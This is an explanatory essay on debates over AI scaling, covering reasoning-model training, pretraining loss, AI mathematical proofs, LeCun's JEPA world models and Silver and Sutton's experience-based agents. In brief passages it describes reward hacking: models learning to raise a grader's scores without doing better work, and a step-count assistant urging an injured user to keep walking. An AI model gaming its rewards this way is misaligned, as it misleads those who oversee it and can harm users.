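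Training starts with problems whose answers a computer can check. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, is a convenient example because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each time writing out its working and then an answer. A simple program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a further reward for using the required layout. It then compares each reward *r* with those of the other attempts:

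*A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group*

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. This cycle repeats thousands of times with other problems.

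Training grades only the model's final answer, so if a correct attempt contains a pointless detour, as it may, training makes the detour more probable too. But helpful habits, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so they become more common over many problems. DeepSeek found that its model's working grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not reward length.

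R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent during training. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the score reached 86.7 per cent. OpenAI reported a similar jump, from 12 per cent for GPT-4o to 74 per cent for o1, or 83 per cent with 64 attempts.

The method fails when all 16 attempts are wrong, because every reward then equals the average, *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that solves it once in a thousand tries has less than a 2 per cent chance. Irpan had described this difficulty in 2018. Pretraining avoids it by supplying a model that is already right some of the time.

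The method also needs a reliable way to check the model's output. Mathematical answers can be checked, and engineers can run code against tests, but there is no comparable check for a business plan or an essay. A second network can grade such work, but the model may then learn to get higher grades without producing better work. DeepSeek avoided neural graders in R1-Zero for that reason.

### New strategy or extension?

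Researchers can use pretraining loss to separate the effect of larger pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study at OpenAI, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a pretrained model's loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. He compared this loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests on one scale. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives his figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

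| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

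The table also helps explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed people. It was considerably better than GPT-4o, as a bigger model should be, but by the time it came out, o1 had already made a larger improvement over GPT-4o by a cheaper method.

This can be called a change of strategy because, for about two years, most of OpenAI's progress came from rewarding correct answers and having models generate more reasoning before answering, and little came from better prediction of text. Critics such as Irpan had also recommended something similar years earlier.

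The case for calling it an extension seems stronger, because the laboratories kept the same kind of network and the same pretraining. They also already had a reinforcement learning stage, which since 2022 had rewarded answers that people preferred. The new step was to reward answers that a program could verify, and then to scale up that training. It was also cheap at first. DeepSeek put its cost for the R1 models at about $294,000, after spending roughly $6 million on the underlying model.

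Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found further support for this view in 2025. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original pretrained models solved more when given hundreds. So at that stage reinforcement learning seemed mostly to make models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. This is less clear for the much longer training runs since then.

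Critics who said that pretraining alone would stall were therefore right about OpenAI for a while, but OpenAI did not have to abandon language models to make progress.

### Chollet's test

François Chollet, who designed the well-known ARC-AGI test, had been harsher in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1. He told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He complained that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had drawn attention and money away from everything else.

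Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver is unlikely to have seen the rule before, so memorised knowledge should help little. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, though he did not think o3 was AGI.

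Chollet then released a harder version of the test, on which o3 scored about 3 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on it in February 2026. A third version followed in March, made of small interactive games without instructions, and the leading models scored below 1 per cent at its launch. Chollet builds each version around what current models find hard, so low scores at launch are little guide to how long scores will stay low.

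His complaint about secrecy has held up better than his estimate of the delay. OpenAI had been keeping its recipe secret, and when DeepSeek published a similar one, laboratories everywhere could use it within weeks. The delay is hard to estimate because nobody can measure what other methods would have achieved with the money that went into language models.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not reason. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 disks and 1,023 for 10.

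On easy puzzles, ordinary language models matched or outperformed reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, the models wrote out less reasoning, though their output limit allowed more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

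Critics soon found flaws. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no solution, yet the Apple researchers had counted the models' failures on these puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write out every move. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks take more than 80,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Alex Lawsen, who wrote a widely shared reply, asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote one. (Lawsen listed an AI model as his co-author and later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes of its own.)

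The limit on length does not explain every failure, because the models were already failing at 10 disks, where a solution takes only about 10,000 tokens. A small, steady error rate might explain the rest. If a model gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time, it has a 53 per cent chance of a perfect solution with 7 disks and a 0.6 per cent chance with 10. The drop looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though the model is just as accurate on each move.

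The surviving finding is that reasoning models could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures by writing out every step. People can't either, so they use computers for such work. The laboratories were already giving their models the same tools.

### GPT-5 and the impression of a plateau

GPT-5 was expected to settle doubts about scaling, but its reception in August 2025 strengthened them. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says its list was drafted before the launch and needed no changes afterwards, which it takes as a sign of how uneventful the model was. It also criticizes GPT-5 for often misjudging which questions needed careful thought.

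GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, three points above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. People had expected an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released improvements as it made them, so its users had already seen most of the gains since GPT-4 by the time GPT-5 came out in August. The best score on the index then rose to 155 in December and nearly 159 the following March.

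Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on the index accelerated around April 2024, with the best score growing almost twice as fast over the next two years or so as over the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The people who saw a plateau in the summer of 2025 did so during the fastest progress the index had recorded, at least on the kinds of task that such tests include.

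### Pretraining speeds up again

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted laboratories to use the measure to agree on limits to development, but the record is also relevant to the debate about scaling. OpenAI measures how well each model predicts a sample of the company's own code that the model has not seen. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model from 2026. This means that the typical probability each model gave the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent.

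Most of the later improvement came in a few months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes how little changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This is the best evidence that the reports of November 2024 were accurate when published. They were wrong about what would happen next, as was Sutskever if he meant that the supply of text had set a lasting limit.

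The reason pretraining sped up is less clear. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the research. gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and new chips all at once. If so, the sevenfold figure compares a stall with the catching up that followed. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 or 0.06 a year, more than twice the slow rate but well below the fast one.

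The measurements may also exaggerate the bend. OpenAI split text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that the record does not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it should. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

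Progress at Anthropic also sped up, by a different measure. METR investigated the company for months with unusual access. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Little of this looks like the brute scaling that Marcus attacked. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By Transformer's figures, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations just to continue the old trend in size. OpenAI did train its largest model yet in 2026, but Anthropic's progress shows that better methods could achieve a great deal with a tenth of the computation that trend required, or less.

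### Proofs and exam scores

Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began when it moved to the model with a loss of about 0.76. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of these results. thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from one standard prompt, and produced 722 manuscripts. It used an average of three hours of computation for each solution it found. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a computer-checked proof.

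The collection includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations that each link two unknowns, such as "*x* minus *y* leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7". In each list, either almost all the equations can hold at once or almost none can. The conjecture is that, for large enough divisors, telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

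The proof has consequences for many practical problems. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and the proof shows that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge chose promising directions and Claude developed the arguments, which he was increasingly unable to follow. The proof fills about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups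 confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, using several independent checkers.

In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning struggled even with arithmetic and that symbolic methods were much better placed to reason through complex situations. The proofs refute any strong version of the claim that systems built on language models cannot reason. Marcus now credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run code or verify results, and sees it as support for hybrid systems. Lean is a symbolic tool, and nobody would trust 17 million lines without it, but it only checked the proofs that the language model came up with. The laboratories achieved this by improving the model and connecting it to existing software, a much smaller change than Marcus's criticisms implied they would need.

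Mathematicians have reservations about the proofs. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was excited by the Riemann proof but noted that no human fully understands it yet. OpenAI had already proved a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids in a 166-page paper in September. Specialists told NPR that they had so far learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). A Cambridge team then found that the computer-checked version contains a different proof from the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The result could still be correct, but a system is less useful to science if it cannot explain its discoveries to experts.

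Exam scores have risen just as steeply. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, the best model scored 8 per cent in early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent in November 2026, using tools. The first score was artificially low because the exam's makers had removed questions that the models of the time could answer. The later score is more informative, since it shows that models can now answer most of a set of questions that experts wrote to defeat them.

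In mathematics and exams, someone else has set the question and there is a definite answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers works best under these conditions, so the results are limited evidence of what models can do elsewhere. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that ordinary work is different. Many forecasts rely on METR's estimates of the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Marcus mentions an estimate of 16 hours for one 2026 model on software tasks, at a 50 per cent success rate. Naam uses internal OpenAI data to show that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the length of real tasks that models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

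This is a good reason to discount forecasts that simply extend a benchmark's curve, but a weaker argument that progress has stalled, because the tasks in Naam's data still got longer.

### What the models still lack

The results of 2026 do little to resolve some of the older doubts, most clearly the one about continual learning, which Hassabis named in January as a possible missing breakthrough. Reinforcement learning improves a model before release, but the released model still doesn't learn from use. A laboratory could in principle keep training it as people use it, but training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, and a model that learned from every user might reveal one customer's secrets to another. Safety tests done before release would also become less accurate as the model changed.

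As workarounds, engineers let a model keep notes and read them later, or put earlier conversations into its input. *Second Thoughts* lists memory and continuous learning among the things that may be missing, but concedes that ChatGPT has a form of memory and that its author doesn't really know what the missing ingredient is. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferred layout, but less well for skills, just as a person cannot learn to play the violin by reading a diary of someone else's lessons.

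None of the proofs or exams tested physical skill, so they are weaker evidence of AGI by Hassabis's definition than by OpenAI's. The training method is also hard to apply to robots. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made roughly 5 million attempts at problems in reinforcement learning, far more than a robot arm could make in a reasonable time, and no simple program can decide whether a robot has tidied a kitchen properly. Simulations make it easier to run many attempts, provided that they are accurate enough.

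Those 5 million attempts also show how poor sample efficiency remains. A gifted student prepares for the AIME with perhaps a few thousand problems. Pretraining is even less efficient. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old has heard or read something like 100 million words, so the models used about 100,000 times as much language. In mathematics, a laboratory can make up for this by generating and checking as many problems as it can pay for. But an engineer investigating a rare kind of bridge failure may have only three earlier cases to learn from, and more computing power will not add to them.

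## Researchers who left to try other methods, 2025 to 2026

Some prominent researchers think that language models will never fill these gaps, and two of them have left large laboratories to try other methods. Yann LeCun left Meta in December 2025 to build systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensor data. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to build systems that learn by trial and error without any human data. Investors gave each of their companies more than $1 billion in the spring of 2026. The two men disagree about reinforcement learning, which LeCun has advised researchers to abandon in most cases and Silver's company relies on entirely.

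### LeCun's case against predicting words and pixels

LeCun (2022) published his plan for an alternative in a position paper while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) explained why he thought one was necessary. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can learn within minutes to clear the table and load the dishwasher, which no robot could do. He argued that people learn these tasks quickly because they already know how the world works, whereas a language model has only a limited understanding of the reality its text describes. He also listed mathematics and tool use among language models' weaknesses, but results from 2026 have made that part of his list out of date.

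He also objected that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. Reasoning models largely avoid this limit by writing more tokens for harder questions. Silver and Sutton (2025) note in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a model able to add to its own input can in principle carry out any algorithm.

LeCun thinks that training a network to predict the next frame of a video, instead of the next word, is also the wrong objective. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there are too many possible next frames to list. A network trained to output a single frame with the least squared error will average the possibilities. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best guess is grey (0.5), so a ball that might bounce left or right becomes a faint smear in both places. Newer video generators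 avoid the blur by producing one plausible future, but they still have to draw details that a robot doesn't need, such as every blade of grass on a lawn it is crossing.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's best-known argument is that a system that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the errors are independent. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

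*P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ*

If the chance of an error at each token, *e*, is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun told his MIT audience that this was not fixable "without a major redesign".

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful, including the assumption that errors are independent. At this error rate, a 1,000-token answer contains one error on average. If errors come in runs of ten, about 90 per cent of answers have none. Runs are likely, because a model that gets a date wrong early on will probably repeat the mistake.

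Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, add that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and they give these key tokens a separate error rate. They suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which would make long answers much more reliable. Their evidence doesn't support this step. If the share stays at 9 per cent, a text ten times as long has ten times as many key tokens, and its chance of being correct still falls exponentially, though more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

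A better reply to LeCun is that models can recover from mistakes. His formula treats every error as permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a more formal treatment, also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot roll back its own early mistakes. A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that the last step looks wrong and try again. Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 0.01 probability of recovering at each token. In the long run it is on track 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) of the time, or about 91 per cent, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million.

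Reinforcement learning on final answers encourages models to recover from mistakes, as DeepSeek found when its model learned to check its own work. Outside checks help even more, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can then replace it. By LeCun's formula, which doesn't account for such corrections, Claude would have had practically no chance of getting all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof right.

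The formula fits tasks where every step must be right and nothing reveals a mistake, such as writing out all the moves for the Tower of Hanoi. It is also a fair warning about long factual reports that nobody checks. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one helps when a model makes different mistakes each time, but not when it lacks a fact, because every attempt then fails in the same way. So LeCun identified a real problem with long, unchecked output, but he did not show that language models are doomed.

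### Predicting an abstract representation

LeCun's proposed alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two main parts. An encoder turns what a camera sees into a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. A predictor takes the current representation and an action, and estimates what the next representation will be. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses a recent version, gives the quantity that training minimises, here in simpler notation:

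*L = average of ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR(E)*

In this formula, *x* is what the camera sees now, *a* is the action and *y* is what the camera sees next. *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose the representation were only two numbers, the position and speed of a ball. If the predictor outputs (2.5, 0.5) and the next picture is encoded as (2.4, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.01. The formula doesn't require the system to draw the lawn under the ball. If the grass moves unpredictably, training lowers the error by leaving the grass out of the representation.

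In the last term, *R(E)* penalizes representations that bunch together, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. Without this term, the encoder could give every picture the same numbers, which would make the predictor always right but useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to driving, calls this representation collapse.

A subtler risk is that the encoder may drop something that is hard to predict but important, such as whether a child on the pavement is about to step into the road. LeCun's plan includes extra variables to represent the different possible outcomes. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, researchers have so far studied a probabilistic JEPA only in theory and in toy experiments.

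### V-JEPA 2 and its robot results

LeCun's team at Meta ran the most substantial test of the idea, before he left. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the system predict the representation of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict the effects of the arm's movements. The recordings included failures and had no task labels or rewards.

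The video training was useful in itself. In one test, the system watched people cooking and predicted what each cook would do a second later. The right action was among its five guesses 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for the best earlier system, which used a language model with 8 billion parameters. The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder had about 1 billion. This supports LeCun's claim that systems learn things from video that they do not learn from text, although accuracy fell when the system predicted further ahead.

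To control the arm, an operator supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The planner encodes the picture and looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to the encoded goal. It tries 800 random actions in the predictor, keeps the best, draws 800 new ones similar to those, and does this ten times. The arm then makes the chosen movement, which is at most about 13 centimetres. A camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

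Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data and ran each task ten times per laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a system that imitates recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
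| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room with no practice at the task. But they come from only 20 trials per task, so the true success rate for placing a cup could easily be from 56 to 94 per cent. The robot also succeeded far more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though it has to grasp the box before placing it, so the success rates must depend heavily on how the team set up each task.

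The system had a good deal of human help. People divided picking and placing into steps by giving it two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and a fixed timetable for moving from each picture to the next. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

To test LeCun's objection to predicting pixels, Assran and colleagues also planned a robot's movements with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generation model. Planning each movement with Cosmos took four minutes, and the robot failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds while considering ten times as many actions, about 150 times faster per action. This is strong evidence that generating video was an impractical way to control a robot in 2025. It is weaker evidence against pixel prediction in general, because this was apparently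 the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and nobody had designed the model for speed.

JEPA systems also have compounding errors. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so the predictions get worse the further ahead the system plans. Even single steps are imprecise. In one test, the correct movement was about 10 centimetres, but the system rated one of about 5 centimetres best. V-JEPA 2 compensates by observing its surroundings again after every movement, much as a language model corrects its code by running it and reading the error messages.

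LeCun proposes handling long tasks by planning at several levels. In his example, a traveller going from an office at New York University to Paris first plans to reach the airport, then plans how to find a taxi to get there, then how to walk down to the street. A higher-level model would predict the results of whole stages, and a lower-level one would work out the movements. His team was training such a system on toy problems in 2023, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't plan at several levels.

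Research since then has improved the method more than it has widened the range of tasks the method can handle. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-authored, trains the encoder and predictor together directly from pixels. *LePlanner* (September 2026) describes a planner for such models and tests it on tasks much simpler than loading a dishwasher, such as going through a doorway between two rooms and pushing an object into place.

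Other researchers combine the two kinds of prediction. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs them as video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), this lets people compare its predictions with what actually happens.

### Silver and Sutton's "era of experience"

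LeCun emphasises how much infants learn about objects and gravity by watching. Silver also used the example of a baby, but to show how a system might learn by acting. In a talk that Physics World describes, he played a video of a baby picking up toys, turning them over and putting them down.

In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely, by itself, to make it superhuman at most of them. Good human data is also running out, and Silver, like Sutskever, has compared it to a fossil fuel. Experience is renewable because an agent produces more whenever it acts, and that experience becomes more useful as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people,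 then generated 100 million more by trying steps in a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton want agents to operate in long streams of experience instead of separate conversations. This would require continual learning. A health assistant, for instance, would follow a user's sleep and exercise for months, learn from what happened after each piece of advice, and sometimes accept a short-term setback for a long-term gain.

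They also want what they call grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action rather than from someone's opinion of it beforehand. An expert can judge whether a cake recipe looks good, but someone has to eat the cake to know how it tastes. If experts reward recipes they have only read, a system can't learn to make a better cake than those experts can recognise on paper.

No single measurement suits every user, so Silver and Sutton propose a second neural network to set the reward. If a user asks for help getting fitter, this network might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps into one number, which the agent would learn to raise. The user would occasionally rate their satisfaction, and the network would use those ratings to adjust the combination.

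This would make rewards more flexible, but agents could still earn them in ways nobody wanted, a problem Irpan described in 2018. An assistant rewarded for a user's step count might urge someone with an injured knee to keep walking, and the user would complain only after the damage was done. Silver and Sutton think such feedback would often correct a bad reward in time, but they admit there is no guarantee. They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

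### Where the experience would come from

Go and formal mathematics allow an unlimited number of fast, exact trials. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. If each game had been a laboratory experiment lasting one day, a thousand robots working in parallel would have needed about 120 years. Silver and Sutton recognise that physical experience takes time, and think this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

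Simulators are faster, but someone has to build an accurate enough one. Silver and Sutton write that earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep learning after its release. If they are right, a company that trains its agents mainly in simulation will still have to solve continual learning.

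Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting a harder task than the one described in the paper. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia, that the company's system will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs. An agent that starts from nothing has to find its first rewards by luck, a difficulty that pretraining mostly removes.

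The best evidence for learning without human data is still AlphaGo Zero, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. In 2026, language models trained on human text and then with reinforcement learning proved theorems that no person had proved. This fits what Silver and Sutton wrote, since they objected only to relying on imitation alone, but it counts against the stricter view that learning from human data prevents a system from going beyond it.

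### Meta's reorganisation and LeCun's exit

Meta had been a good place for LeCun's research. He founded its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013, and FAIR worked on many methods while a separate group built most of Meta's Llama language models. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. In June Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division included both FAIR and the language-model teams, and LeCun now reported to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR.

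So when its language models fell behind, Meta put more money and authority into language models. This was a reasonable way to catch up with competitors, but it left less room for a chief scientist who thought they were all on the wrong road. LeCun announced his departure in November. The following July he was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. (He also dislikes the term AGI, because he thinks no intelligence is truly general.)

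Other researchers have left for similar reasons. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation, which works on continual learning. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Tworek said that this kind of fundamental research was no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI.

### What investors have paid for

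LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. Sacra's *AMI Labs* puts the company's value after the investment at about $4.5 billion and lists Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota's venture fund among the investors. LeCun is executive chairman. The chief executive, Alex LeBrun, previously ran Nabla, which makes AI assistants for doctors and will get early access to AMI's models. This access is weak evidence of outside demand, because LeCun was already an adviser to Nabla and LeBrun remains its chairman, according to TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*.

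Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Its investors include Google, Nvidia and the British state's AI fund (Welingelichte Kringen, *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had recruited six senior people, some from Google DeepMind, and given them the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

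World Labs is the third large company in this group. Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet data set, co-founded it in 2024 after a career mainly at Stanford. Its models generate three-dimensional scenes that a user can explore, so they produce the visible detail that LeCun wants to leave out. In September 2026 the chip company AMD announced a definitive agreement to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares, and it expects to complete the purchase by the end of the year if regulators approve (*AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*, IT-Online, 2026). AMD wants to learn how new kinds of models will use its chips, and it could benefit from that even if world models never lead to AGI.

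The companies have shown much less than these sums might suggest. World Labs has a product, Marble, which turns text, pictures or video into 3D worlds that users can download. AMI has no product yet. Okaz reports in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* that AMI's co-founder Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, told TechCrunch that the company was still researching and building, and gave no plans or dates for a product. The strongest results for LeCun's method therefore still come from his time at Meta. Ineffable's public record so far consists of funding, recruitment and a computing contract, and the case for its method rests on Silver's work at DeepMind.

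This is not a sign of failure, because both companies are about a year old and OpenAI took more than four years to produce GPT-3. But investors may value a company highly even if they believe its method will probably fail, because they will pay for a small chance of a very large return. If they thought AMI had a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $100 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing, $4.5 billion would be a fair price.

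### Google DeepMind's own world models

A large laboratory can work on both language models and world models. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta alongside AMI and World Labs as companies building world models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a world from a written description and draws it frame by frame as a user moves around. At launch, it could keep a world consistent for a few minutes.

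In November 2025 Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent that uses its Gemini language model to follow instructions in video games. The researchers also tested it in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated. After learning from human players, SIMA 2 could practise in a new game without further human examples, while Gemini set tasks and estimated how well it did.

This is one possible source of Silver's environments and rewards. One model generates the world and another judges the agent's performance, but both can be wrong. If a generated cup passes through a table, the agent may learn that cups do this. It may also learn to get high scores from the judging model without completing the task. Both models learned from human data, which Ineffable wants to do without.

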